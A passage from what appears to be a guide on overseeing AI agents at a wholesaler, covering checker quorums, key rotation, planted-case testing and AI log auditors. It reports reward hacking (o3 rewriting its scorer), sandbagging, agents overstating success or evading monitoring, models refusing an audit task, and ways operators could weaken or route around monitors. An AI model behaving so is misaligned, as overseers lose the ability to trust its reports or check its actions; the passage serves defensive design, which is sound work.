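The simple rule works well if any one checker can stop an action. A fourth checker can't make the other three miss anything, so at worst it catches nothing new, but it does add false stops. If each checker wrongly stops 2% of good actions, and their mistakes are independent, three checkers stop 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, and ten stop 18.3%. Assuming nearly all of the wholesaler's 20,000 daily actions are good, three checkers would cause roughly 1,200 false stops a day and ten would cause 3,700. At a minute each, clearing them would take about three full-time reviewers in the first case and nine in the second. Reviewers with that many false alarms may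 well start approving stopped actions without checking them, and the extra checkers would then reduce detection.

### When an addition weakens oversight

The simple rule fails when an action needs approval from *k* of *n* checkers. Suppose two of three checkers must approve a payment, and each independently misses 10% of the bad ones. A bad payment is then approved 2.8% of the time. If the firm adds a fourth checker with the same miss rate and still requires two approvals, the figure rises to 5.2%, because there are more pairs of checkers that could both miss a bad payment. Requiring three approvals out of four would cut it to 0.4%.

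Additions can do more damage when the operator chooses the new members. Suppose the wholesaler runs two of its five witnesses and outside organisations run the other three. To rewrite entries that all five have already countersigned, the wholesaler needs three signatures, so it has to win over one outsider. If it adds two more witnesses of its own, it has four signatures and needs nobody. In general, an operator that runs *m* witnesses needs *k* − *m* outsiders:

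| Change to the witnesses | Run by the firm | Run by outsiders | Signatures required | Outsiders needed for a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Add two run by the firm | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Add two run by the firm and raise the threshold | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Swap one outsider for one run by the firm | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Remove one outsider | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Remove one outsider and lower the threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

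Removing an outside witness means the log can keep working with at most one witness absent, instead of two. This doesn't by itself make the log easier to rewrite, although the simple rule treats removals as the danger. The harm is likely to come later, when the log has stopped a few times and someone sensibly proposes requiring two signatures instead of three.

Adding an honest witness can weaken the arrangement. If outsiders run all five witnesses and each version of the log needs three signatures, the operator needs one dishonest witness to create a split view. If a sixth honest outsider joins and the threshold stays at three, the operator can create a split view without any dishonest witnesses, because three can sign each version in good faith. Unless the witnesses compare tree heads, the threshold has to rise to four.

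The fix is to judge each change by its effect, whatever it is called. No change may lower the number of independent parties whose agreement someone would need to defeat the checks. The firm has to calculate that number separately for approving a bad payment, rewriting the log and showing different people different versions of the log, because a change can lower it for one of these and not the others. Two new witnesses with the same parent company count as one party. Software can calculate the number, but a person has to establish who owns each party.

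This rule can forbid changes that look reasonable. In the system that Metere built for supervising agents on supercomputers, the number of signatures required depends on the number of coordinators. With three coordinators, all three must sign, so producing two conflicting versions of the record would take three dishonest coordinators. With four, three must still sign, so two dishonest coordinators would be enough, but the system keeps working when one coordinator is down. The strict rule forbids going from three to four but allows going straight from three to five. Four of the five must then sign, so forging a second version still takes three dishonest coordinators, and the system can keep working with one coordinator down.

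Additions shouldn't always take effect immediately, either. During one live run of Metere's system, the software promoted a machine to coordinator before the machine was ready. With three coordinators at that point, every vote was necessary, so everything stopped until the machine came up. A candidate must now sign a position in the record that is at most 32 blocks old, to prove that it is running, is up to date and has its key. Metere tested these membership changes but didn't prove them correct, and says there is no existing machine-checked proof for this kind of system that he could have reused.

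### Replacing a key or a member

Replacing a checker means removing one and adding another, so a firm that allows quick additions needs to make sure nobody uses a replacement to get around the rule on removals. Three published designs deal with parts of this problem.

#### Both keys sign

Under the IETF draft on records for AI agents, a witness that changes its key should sign one statement with both the old key and the new one. The statement should name the witness, both keys and the number of the new period, and the log should then record the change. If only one key had to sign, anyone who could edit the directory of witnesses could substitute a key of their own, and readers would start trusting the wrong party. Signatures the witness made before the change remain valid under the old key.

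This procedure needs the old key's signature, so it fails if that key is lost. Under the draft, an agent that loses its key can recover its identity only by a method that the log recorded before the loss, such as a spare key kept offline. Any other restoration must be labelled as an administrative decision. The draft has no equivalent rule for witnesses. The wholesaler could apply the same rule to them, or treat a witness that lost its key as a new one, whose first countersignature proves very little.

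#### The old group and the new group approve

The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates safely, protects a whole group of keys. A file called the root lists the trusted keys and says how many must sign. To change the group, its members follow these steps:

1. They write a new root, with a version number exactly one higher than the last.
2. Enough of the old keys sign it to meet the old threshold.
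3. Enough of the new keys sign it to meet the new threshold.
4. Each user's software checks both sets of signatures, counting each key only once, before it trusts the new root.

If the first version of the root requires two signatures and the second requires three, the second needs at least two signatures from the old list and three from the new one. A computer that has been switched off for a year downloads every version it missed and checks them in order before trusting the latest list. An attacker who controls the download server can hide a new root, so that users keep trusting a key the group has removed. Each root therefore has an expiry date, after which the software stops and reports a problem.

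With the wholesaler's five key holders, these checks leave two gaps. If the firm replaces one holder, three of the four who remain can meet both thresholds alone, so the newcomer never has to prove that they have their key. Requiring the incoming key to sign, as the IETF draft does for witnesses, would fix this. The second gap is more serious. No check compares a new root's strength with the old one's, so three of the five holders could approve a list with one name and a threshold of one. To prevent this, the firm also needs its rule against lowering the number of independent parties.

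If thieves hold enough old keys to meet the threshold, they can sign a new root themselves, and the owner has to reach every user by some other route. According to the specification, safely recovering from this is "nearly impossible". That is a good reason to require more signatures to change the group than to approve an ordinary decision.

#### Additions and removals in one record

KERI is a protocol for managing keys without a central authority. It fixes the basic flaw in older systems, insecure key rotation, according to Trust over IP, which publishes a KERI specification. An older list of KERI's data fields from the Decentralized Identity Foundation includes the witnesses to remove, the witnesses to add and the number of witnesses required. Other fields hold a sequence number, the hash of the previous event and a commitment to the next set of signing keys, which makes it harder for someone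 who steals the current keys to choose their replacements.

Putting removals, additions and the threshold in one record would help the wholesaler, because a reader could work out the resulting membership and count the independent parties before accepting any of the changes. If the three changes came separately, each might look harmless. In KERI, however, the same set of fields covers an identity's signing keys and its witnesses, so whoever controls the keys apparently also chooses the witnesses. That suits someone protecting their own identity from thieves, but at the wholesaler it would let the operator choose who watches it.

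#### Approvals from someone who has left

A removed key holder may have approved hundreds of changes, and the firm shouldn't have to get them all approved again. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, approvals signed before a person's removal remain valid, with a note that the person has since left, and the software rejects any signed later. But a departed employee who still has the key could sign an approval today and date it last month. The firm can prevent this by accepting an old approval only if a log state countersigned by witnesses shows that it was recorded before the removal.

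Metere closes a related loophole by tying each approval to a particular version of the membership list. Otherwise, someone could save an approval to retire a coordinator and use it months later, when the group has changed and might need that coordinator.

### Why removal must stay possible

If no one could remove a checker, a single failure could stop the firm. When every checker must approve each payment, a checker that crashes blocks all payments. So does one that objects to everything, although it appears to be working. A compromised checker is worse, because it can approve fraudulent payments and may also reveal to an attacker what the firm looks for.

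Metere's system automatically removes a coordinator that signs two conflicting statements about the same step, and anyone can verify the two signatures. A removed coordinator can never return under the same identity, although one that retired can return with a new approval. There is no such proof against a checker that always objects, since its objections might be right. Staff have to compare them with what the bank and suppliers later confirm before somebody decides whether to remove the checker.

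#### How many votes removal takes

A removal vote can fail if the members who deserve removal can block it. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose an economy of AI agents with different owners, governed by contracts on a blockchain, where a panel of people can halt agents and settle disputes. Removing a panellist takes two-thirds of the panel, or two votes on a panel of three. They note that two bribed panellists on such a panel would control every decision, and the honest one could never remove them.

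Ruan and Zhang calculate that a panel needs at least seven members to remove two bribed panellists without their help, because the five honest votes then meet the two-thirds requirement. They recommend seven, but the software allows as few as five. On a panel of five, the three honest members would be one vote short. The procedure for changing settings such as the minimum panel size, as written, checks only one panellist's signature. One bribed panellist could apparently reduce the minimum from seven to five, and if two members then left, the panel could no longer remove a corrupt pair. The repair rule would catch this, because it treats the minimum size as part of the membership.

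#### A freeze that is hard to lift

Because a corrupt majority can outvote everyone else, Ruan and Zhang add an automatic watchdog. It flags a panellist who approves more than 95% of requests, approves more than 20 in a row, or loosens more than three settings in 30 days. If one person gets two flags, the system freezes. Every panellist without a flag must agree to lift the freeze, so one honest panellist among them can keep it in place.

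One panellist on holiday could also keep the freeze in place. After 72 hours, the system therefore moves to a limited mode in which agents may finish their current step but can't start anything new. This seems better than lifting the freeze automatically, which would let attackers wait it out.

The approval limits would work badly at the wholesaler. Ruan and Zhang estimate that an honest panellist who approves 85% of requests has about a 4% chance of triggering an alert in 30 days, rising to 24% for one who approves 95%. A good payment checker might well approve 94% of payments, because most payments are fine. It would approve any given run of 20 payments about 29% of the time, so with thousands of payments a day it would trigger an alert almost immediately. The limit on loosened settings is more useful because it could catch someone who weakens the checks in several small steps, none of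 which looks important alone. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the watchdog needs to be calibrated against real behaviour before it is used in production.

### A silent member or a departed one

A checker that stops answering may have left, broken down or been disconnected by an attacker, and its silence looks the same in each case. If the approval rule requires "a majority of the active checkers" and the software drops silent ones from the count, an attacker can reduce the number of approvals required by disconnecting checkers.

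*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that better detection of lost connections can't solve this. Its example is a group of robots, each assigned to watch one sector, and a central program that must decide whether every sector was watched. In one case, a robot leaves the group and nobody covers its sector. In the other, the robot stays and watches its sector, but an attacker blocks its report. The central program receives the same messages in both cases, even if it knows perfectly which robots it can reach. Any definite answer would be wrong in one of them, so a program that must never be wrong has to answer "unknown" in both.

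The program can tell the cases apart if each arrival and departure is itself a numbered record, delivered as reliably as the other evidence. A robot that leaves then sends a departure record, while one that an attacker has silenced doesn't. Kekatos and colleagues tested this on a monitor for four robots, with simulated communications and six missions for each approach:

| How the program treated a silent robot | False reports that all was well | Left undecided although the robot had left | Decided correctly |
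|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed it had left | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumed it was still a member | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Relied on departure records | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The test was small, but its counts don't affect the argument. Kekatos and colleagues assume that members are honest and never forge an event, and the argument depends on that assumption. At the wholesaler, an administrator could remove a checker that keeps objecting by falsely recording that it has left. A departure record therefore needs the departing checker's signature or, if the checker has stopped working, signatures from enough key holders to authorize its removal.

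Replacing a checker also leaves a gap in the evidence. In Kekatos and colleagues' design, a coordinator that replaces a failed one publishes a marker covering everything since the last report that the central program confirmed receiving. Conclusions about that period stay open until the robots resend their records. The wholesaler could likewise mark payments that went through while a checker was down, and treat them as unchecked until the replacement has examined them.

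Whether a loss is noticed also depends on who numbers the records. In another simulation, Kekatos and colleagues destroyed a coordinator along with reports it hadn't yet passed on. When the coordinator had assigned the numbers, the loss stayed hidden for 22 rounds of verdicts, until the mission ended. When each robot numbered its own reports, the gap became visible after 7 rounds, when the affected robot next reported. The false all-clears stopped only when each verdict was limited to the period with complete evidence. So each of the wholesaler's checkers should number its own answers, and the firm should not state that "all payments were checked" until those numbers are complete.

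Metere's system automatically removes silent machines, counting blocks instead of relying on a clock. Removal is safe in this system because it applies to the machines under supervision, which lose their permission to act; coordinators are exempt. Automatically removing a silent checker would instead weaken supervision, because the agents would keep running with one fewer check.

### Scheduled rotation

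Rotation is the planned replacement of a key, a witness or a checker. Replacing a key regularly limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, and no knowledge is lost if the owner stays the same. Replacing a checker is a harder decision. People who review the same team's work for years may become lenient, but they also learn things a new checker may not know, such as which suppliers send odd invoices.

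In financial auditing, EU law generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, while US law makes the lead partner step aside after five and lets the firm stay. Changing only the partner keeps more knowledge, but the new partner inherits colleagues' earlier judgements and may be reluctant to overturn them. Operators can't simply copy these intervals for AI checkers, because the causes of leniency are different.

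Familiarity is more likely to affect the people and agents around a checker than the checker itself, because a model with fixed settings doesn't become more lenient toward the agents it checks. Staff who adjust an agent's instructions tend to keep the versions that get approved, so the agent may get better at passing that particular checker whether or not its work improves. Attackers can also learn what the checker approves through repeated attempts. Staff may also relax the checker's threshold after each complaint about a blocked payment. Rotating checkers helps with the first two problems, but resetting the threshold would deal with the third with less effort.

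The firm also loses a different kind of knowledge. A new model can read the old one's instructions and past decisions on the first day, but it has no track record, so the firm doesn't yet know which errors it misses or what makes it flag good payments. The wholesaler can reduce that loss by running the old and new checkers together for a while. If any checker can stop a payment, going from three checkers to four for two weeks would raise false stops from 5.9% to 7.8%, or by about 380 a day. The wholesaler could avoid the extra false stops by recording the new checker's answers without acting on them, but then the new checker wouldn't stop any bad payments during the trial.

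The firm shouldn't rotate all its checkers at once, because it would lose every track record. Replacing one of the three every six months would give each checker eighteen months of service. The firm needs to set the dates well in advance. Otherwise a manager could use "routine rotation" as an excuse to replace a checker that had just objected to something with a more lenient one.

Firms can also rotate the work without replacing anybody. In AgentCity, no panellist may be the only approver for more than two consecutive decisions of the same type on one mission. The wholesaler could apply a similar limit to the people who settle disagreements between its checkers, so that the same person doesn't always review a given agent's payments.

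### A change rule for the wholesaler

Suppose the wholesaler has five key holders, one of them from outside the firm, and that three can approve an ordinary policy change. It runs two of the five witnesses, and outsiders run the rest. Its rule for changing checkers, witnesses and key holders could be as follows:

1. **Count first.** Every proposal gives the number of independent parties needed to defeat each check, before and after the change, with the expected rate of false stops and the number of absences the firm could tolerate. The firm refuses any proposal that lowers the first number, including a change to a threshold.
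2. **Additions** take three approvals. The new member starts as soon as it has signed with its own key and passed a short trial.
3. **Removals** take four approvals, including the outsider's, and seven days' notice in the log. The firm sends the notice to every witness, and the member facing removal can publish an objection.
4. **Replacements** follow the removal rule. The old and new keys both sign if the old one is available. One record contains the removal, the addition and any new threshold.
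5. **Silence** never changes the membership. A missing answer counts as missing, never as an approval, and the thresholds stay where they are.

Requiring four approvals makes removal slow, but a planned removal can usually wait. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, as assumed earlier, the firm would be unable to reach four of the five about 8% of the time, or about 15% if one of the four must be the outsider. A more serious limitation is that three honest holders can't remove two corrupt ones, although four can remove one who isn't the outsider. A firm worried about two corrupt holders would need seven holders, with five votes required for removal. The outsider's veto also needs an exception for the outsider's own removal. The firm could give the outsider's vote in that case to a deputy whom the same outside organisation named in advance.

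In an emergency, suspension comes before removal. Any one holder, or the employee on duty, can suspend a checker at once and write the reason in the log. A standby checker, which the firm has already approved and tested under the rule for additions, takes its place. The standby must not share a model or an evidence source with the other two checkers, and payments above €10,000 wait for a person while it is in use. These safeguards matter because someone might suspend a good checker to get the standby.

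If four holders haven't signed a removal notice within 72 hours, all payments pause until four have signed or someone restores the suspended checker. Once four have signed, the standby can continue through the seven days. A suspended witness has no standby, so the log works with the four remaining witnesses and keeps its threshold of three.

Suppose that at nine on Monday morning a vendor's update makes one checker object to every payment. The employee on duty suspends the checker, and the standby takes over within minutes. The €18,400 transfer waits for a reviewer, who compares it with the delivery note and approves it. Four holders sign the removal notice on Wednesday, and the removal takes effect a week later. The new checker then examines a sample of the payments that went through in between.

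If the wholesaler's own software were the only thing enforcing these rules, the administrator could switch them all off. In The Update Framework, each user's computer checks a new list of keys before trusting it, so the publisher can't waive the requirements. The outside witnesses and the bank could do the same here by each keeping the last valid membership list. If the holders hadn't properly approved a new list, the witnesses would refuse to countersign a log under it, and the bank would refuse to release a payment.

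## Testing whether the checkers do their work

A checker that was properly added to the wholesaler's arrangement can still do its job badly. If it raises no objections for a month, the firm can't tell from the log whether there was nothing to find or the checker missed everything. The firm can find out only by comparing the checker's answers with answers that someone has established independently.

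### A routine for testing

The wholesaler could repeat four steps:

1. Plant bad cases. A tester mixes a few known bad actions into ordinary work, such as an invoice with altered bank details, and writes down the right answers in advance.
2. Back-check. A reviewer takes a random sample of the actions that the checkers cleared and compares each one with the bank's and the suppliers' records.
3. Record every miss and every false alarm, with the type of action and the checker involved.
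4. Act on the results, under rules that the firm wrote before it saw them.

A planted case should enter the system where real work enters it. Emailing a false invoice to the firm's usual address tests both whether the payment reaches the checkers and how they judge it. Handing the invoice straight to a checker tests only the checker's judgement, so the tester wouldn't discover that someone had exempted payments under €20,000 from checking. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, found a gap of this kind when they reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. Agents could have used an exploit to keep hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The false invoice should name a bank account that the tester controls, so that the firm gets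 its money back if the payment goes through.

When a planted case gets past the checkers, staff should search the log for similar real actions, repair the checkers and test them again with new cases. The checkers might pass the old cases only because someone wrote a rule for those cases. Until the checkers pass, a person reviews every action of that type. Raising the score at which a checker objects can reduce false alarms, but it also weakens oversight, so the key holders must approve it.

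### How many cases to plant

Suppose a checker misses 5% of bad cases. The chance that it catches 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So catching all 59 planted cases supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, because a checker with a higher miss rate would do that less than one time in twenty. Fifty-eight cases are too few, because the chance would be 5.1%. At the same confidence level, *n* cases without a miss support a miss rate below roughly 3/*n*. Supporting a miss rate below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss. Planting three cases a day, the wholesaler would need 20 days for the first result and 100 days for the second.

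Requiring a perfect score is hard on good checkers. One that misses only 2% of bad cases will usually slip at least once in 59. A longer test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim of a miss rate below 5%:

| Planted cases | Misses allowed | Chance that a checker with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |

The firm has to choose the row beforehand and log each test before it starts. Otherwise the operator could repeat the 59-case test until the checker passed. A checker that misses 5% of cases would have a 63% chance of at least one perfect score in twenty attempts.

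These figures also assume that the planted cases are a random sample of the cases that matter, but nobody can randomly sample frauds that haven't happened yet. A test with 59 copies of one forged invoice, each with a different amount, shows the firm little beyond whether the checker catches that forgery. If 40 of the 59 are duplicate invoices and 19 have altered bank details, a perfect score supports a miss rate for altered details of below about 15%, not 5%. It puts no limit on the miss rate for a type of fraud the tester didn't think of. Even familiar errors may be easier to spot when someone plants them than when the agent makes them, a difference the coincident-failure ratio measures.

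### Re-checking what the checkers cleared

Back-checks can find types of error that nobody thought to plant, but they need a lot of work when bad actions are rare. Suppose 20 of the wholesaler's 20,000 daily actions are seriously bad, such as payments to a fraudster. (Ordinary errors are much more common.) If the checkers catch 98% of the 20, they miss one every two or three days. A reviewer who re-checked 420 cleared actions a day would find a missed one about every four months. If the checkers caught only 60%, the same reviewer would find one about every six days. Random back-checks will therefore show fairly soon if the checkers are failing badly, but they can't distinguish a good checker from a very good one.

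The agents and the administrator shouldn't know in advance which actions the reviewer will pick. The firm can arrange this by drawing the sample only after the witnesses have countersigned the log state that contains those actions. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an October 2026 working paper by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden that models such audits. In their model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't learn of the audit before it acts, and the provider can put strong enough penalties into the agent's objective. More frequent audits also give agents that still break the rules more reason to hide it, so a fall in the number of violations found could mean better behaviour or better concealment. Gans and Holden haven't tested this theoretical prediction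 on deployed agents, but it is a good reason not to treat a month with few detected violations as proof that the audits are working.

### Giving a monitor a reason to look

A human monitor may stop looking. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) works out how an employer could use pay to prevent this. His 2010 working paper of the same name uses the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch, Bob can collect it by reporting one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

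Ann solves this by occasionally taking money from the till herself without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is unless he counts. Rahman mentions that US airport security similarly superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and that Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks mixes in images whose quality is already known.

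In a second, numerical example, Friday is a worker and Robinson is his monitor, and effort costs each of them $1. The owner usually asks Friday to work, but one time in ten secretly asks him to shirk. Robinson earns $1.11 for correctly reporting work, $10 for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report.

| What Robinson does | Average pay | Cost of effort | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
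| Checks, and reports what he sees | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Rests, and always reports "worked" | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Rests, and always reports "shirked" | $1 | $0 | $1 |

At these rates Robinson does equally well whether or not he checks, so slightly higher pay would make checking his best choice. The owner loses Friday's work one time in ten. Rahman points out that the owner could avoid this loss by secretly asking Friday for something that doesn't interrupt his work, like changing the colour of his socks. The wholesaler could similarly plant a payment of €1, provided the checkers treat small payments like large ones.

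#### What the result needs

The monitor must not know which cases the owner arranged. The owner has to commit to the payment rule in advance and be able to prove afterwards what the secret instruction was, although Rahman also gives a version that relaxes the need for proof. The payments may have to be very large. If the owner asks Friday to shirk only one time in a thousand, Robinson has to earn $1,000 for reporting it.

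Collusion is the weakest point. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked for, both can avoid effort and Robinson still gets paid. Rahman replies that they have no particular reason to share this, so keeping quiet remains an equilibrium. That protection is fairly weak when the two work in the same office. Strulovici is more pessimistic in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021). He studies a chain in which each guardian monitors another, none has ethical motives, and any two neighbours can strike a corrupt deal. He concludes that no one will guard the guardians if rewards and punishments are limited.

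The contract also takes away Bob's wage if he truthfully reports that a waiter stole from the till on a night when Ann took nothing. This doesn't matter in Rahman's equilibrium, where the workers do as the owner asks, but it matters for the wholesaler, which expects some real fraud. The wholesaler should reward reviewers for catching planted cases and for alarms that later turn out to be right, and never count an alarm as wrong just because nobody planted the case.

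#### A monitor without wages

The wholesaler's checkers are models. Planted cases can measure how well a model with fixed settings performs, but it earns no wage and doesn't hold back effort, so they can't motivate it. During training, a developer can reward a model for right answers on planted cases, but the model may then learn to recognise only cases that resemble those. Rahman's contract applies more directly to the people around the model. The firm could base part of reviewers' pay on their results on planted cases, and tie a vendor's fee to how its checker does on cases the vendor has never seen.

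#### A principal in doubt

Ann wants to know whether Bob is counting, but an operator with something to hide wants its checkers to miss certain things, and the contract can't help with that. Rahman considers making Friday, the watched party, the principal as well. Friday would then have to put the trick questions to Robinson, the monitor, himself, and could avoid paying Robinson by disobeying his own instruction. Making Robinson the principal doesn't work either. He would have to pay Friday from his own pocket after the work was finished, so he would never confirm that Friday had done it.

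The wholesaler can therefore use secret tests to learn how well its own reviewers work, but the tests give a supplier or tax inspector little reassurance. A dishonest firm could avoid planting anything that resembles its own fraud, or tell the reviewers what to expect.

### How well AI auditors read logs

Some of the best recent evidence on AI checkers comes from *How reliably can AI audit AI?* by Hall and Thompson (2026), who had AI models read logs of other models' work and flag misbehaviour. The logs came from METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 records of agents doing software and research tasks. People had reviewed 2,690 of these records and labelled what the agents did.

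Hall and Thompson looked for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which were in METR's original tests, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but they stayed as close as they could to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A firm that upgrades its checker should first make sure that the new model won't refuse the task.

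The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging when the alarm level was set to flag 5% of harmless logs. Every auditor caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system to solve a programming problem, but instead rewrote the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass. The auditors missed some subtler cases.

The sandbagging figure deserves less confidence than the other one. In most of those cases, METR instructed a model to underperform, and another model then edited the instruction out of the record. METR warns that these prompted cases are often obvious, that it found no severe natural examples, and that some sandbagging probably leaves no trace in a log. It considers a good score on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. The records also concern software and research, so the rates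 for payments could be quite different.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the models they could test don't seem feasible where someone has to catch nearly every case. This is because each gain in detection brings more false alarms. At the wholesaler, a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day.

### Three hundred false alarms a day

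Suppose the wholesaler's checkers do considerably better than that, flagging 98% of bad actions and only 1.5% of good ones. On an average day, they catch 19.6 of the 20 bad actions but also flag about 300 of the 19,980 good ones, so only 6% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, clearing a day's alarms takes nearly 27 hours, which is work for about four full-time reviewers.

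Good actions outnumber bad ones by about a thousand to one, which limits how much better checkers would help. Raising detection from 98% to 100% would not reduce the 300 false alarms. If the number of frauds fell from 20 a day to two, reviewers would still have to clear 300 false alarms and would find only two frauds.

The table compares three ways to reduce the load. It assumes that a second checker dismisses 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones. It also assumes that 600 payments a day, including 12 of the 20 bad actions, go to new or changed bank accounts.

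| Arrangement | False alarms reaching a person | Bad actions reaching a person | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alarm | 300 | 19.6 | 27 |
| Second checker examines every alarm first | 30 | 18.6 | 4 |
| Review a random fifth of the alarms | 60 | 3.9 | 5 |
| Raise alarms only for new or changed bank accounts | 9 | 11.8 | 2 |

A second stage saves the most work for the least loss, at least on these assumptions. It may need a lot of computing, but it examines only what the first stage flags. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this approach in a system that screens its models' outputs. A light check covered everything, and a heavier one examined the small share that the first flagged. This cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1%.

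The second stage can't catch anything the first stage missed. It may also dismiss the hardest real cases if it shares the first checker's blind spots, so a person should still look at some of what it dismisses. In a test of Anthropic's own pre-release audit, the automated auditor alone exposed only one of three models that sabotaged their work. A human auditor found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the system had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

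Reviewing a random fifth of the alarms is a poor way to stop fraud, because four-fifths of the flagged frauds never reach a person. It is much better for measurement. Over 20 days, the sample would contain about 78 real frauds, enough to estimate the daily number of flagged frauds to within about a quarter. The estimate only works if the sample is random. If the firm also wants to prevent large losses, it can review every alarm above a certain amount and sample the rest.

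**Narrower rules** produce the shortest queue, but here they don't cover eight of the 20 bad actions. They make more sense if the firm can prevent those eight in other ways, for example by blocking any payment without a matching order. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, calls this steering: setting an agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts. Steering reduces what people have to watch, but somebody has to foresee the problem.

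The wholesaler would probably do best to combine these. It could block payments that have no order, send the remaining alarms to a second checker, and have a person recheck a random sample of the ones that checker dismisses.

### Approval by habit

A reviewer who dismissed all 320 alarms unread would be right 94% of the time. On most days, nothing would suggest that anything was wrong. People who monitor computer networks already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that these people face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

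In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write that such habits form because each satisfactory experience with an AI system increases people's reliance on it, while severe failures may be too rare to correct this. In the studies they review, people often accepted wrong recommendations, and adding an explanation didn't reliably help. They propose that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. This seems sensible because it is hard to do without looking at the evidence, although a tired reviewer could reuse the same sentence for every decision. The paper is a perspective article and reports no new experiment, so the firm should test the idea before relying on it.

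Relying on the agent's own explanation is a particularly tempting shortcut, and it can lead a reviewer to approve work that the agent has misreported. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe overstatement of success in about 2% and severe evasion of monitoring in about another 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Others claimed approvals that reviewing agents had never given.

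Hiding the agent's reasoning altogether would make some misbehavior harder to detect. METR found that access to the reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging, which may not show in the finished work, but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the code. But *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue and looks innocent. AI reviewers can also be misled. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR noticed that one model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose log it was reading.

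The wholesaler could have its reviewers compare the payment with the invoice, order and delivery note and record a decision before they see the agent's reasoning. They could then use that reasoning to stop a payment, but never to release one that the documents don't support.

Reviewers need their own tests, with cases planted directly in their queue. If four reviewers share three such cases a day, each will take about 79 working days to see 59 of them, so the firm may want to plant more. It should also check that reviewers have the time and authority to act on what they find. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A reviewer who can flag a payment but can't hold it is in that position, however well they score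 on planted cases.

### Who should hold the answers

If the wholesaler is worried only about honest mistakes, its own staff can keep the planted cases and the answer key, as long as the people who adjust the checkers can't see them. If outsiders have to rely on the results, someone the operator doesn't control should hold both. An operator with the key could add a rule for each planted case and get a perfect score without making the checkers better at catching anything else.

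The owner could agree in advance to a year of tests without knowing the dates. The outside tester would then ask a real supplier to send an altered copy of one of its own invoices, so nobody at the wholesaler would have to know. Before the test, the tester would put a hash of the answer key in the log, where the witnesses would countersign it, so anyone could later confirm that the tester didn't change the answers to suit the result. The key should include a long random number, or the administrator could guess likely cases, hash them and look for a match.

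After a test, the operator needs to know enough to repair its checkers. The tester can reveal the cases the checkers missed, never use those again, and keep the rest secret. It can also compare its results with the operator's. If the checkers catch all 59 of the operator's planted cases but miss 14 of the tester's 59, the operator has probably tuned the checkers to its own test or planted cases that are too easy.

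Tests are hard to keep secret from an administrator who sees every invoice. Test payments might all go to accounts at one bank, for example, or arrive on the same day of the month. The tester has to vary such details, and should still expect a determined operator to recognise some of the tests.

Even a secret test shows only how the checkers handle what reaches them. An operator could keep the checkers working properly and send fraudulent payments around them. Planted invoices wouldn't reveal this, and neither would back-checks drawn from the firm's log. The tester should therefore draw part of the back-check sample from the bank's list of transfers and look in the log for each transfer's approval.

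## Bringing in examiners the operator does not control

An outside tester can keep its planted cases secret from the wholesaler and still depend on the wholesaler for next year's contract. The tester writes its report knowing that the wholesaler can hire someone else if it dislikes the report.

### The terms of independence

Six terms decide how far an examiner can go against the operator's wishes:

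- who chooses the examiner
- who pays, and whether the fee depends on the findings
- who can dismiss the examiner or end their access
- what the examiner can see, and who selects it
- whose tools and models the examiner uses
- whether the examiner can publish without the operator's consent

One bad term can undo several good ones, as with Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades. Suppose the bank appoints and pays an accountant to examine the wholesaler's payments, but the accountant can read the log only through a screen that the administrator set up. The administrator then decides what the accountant sees.

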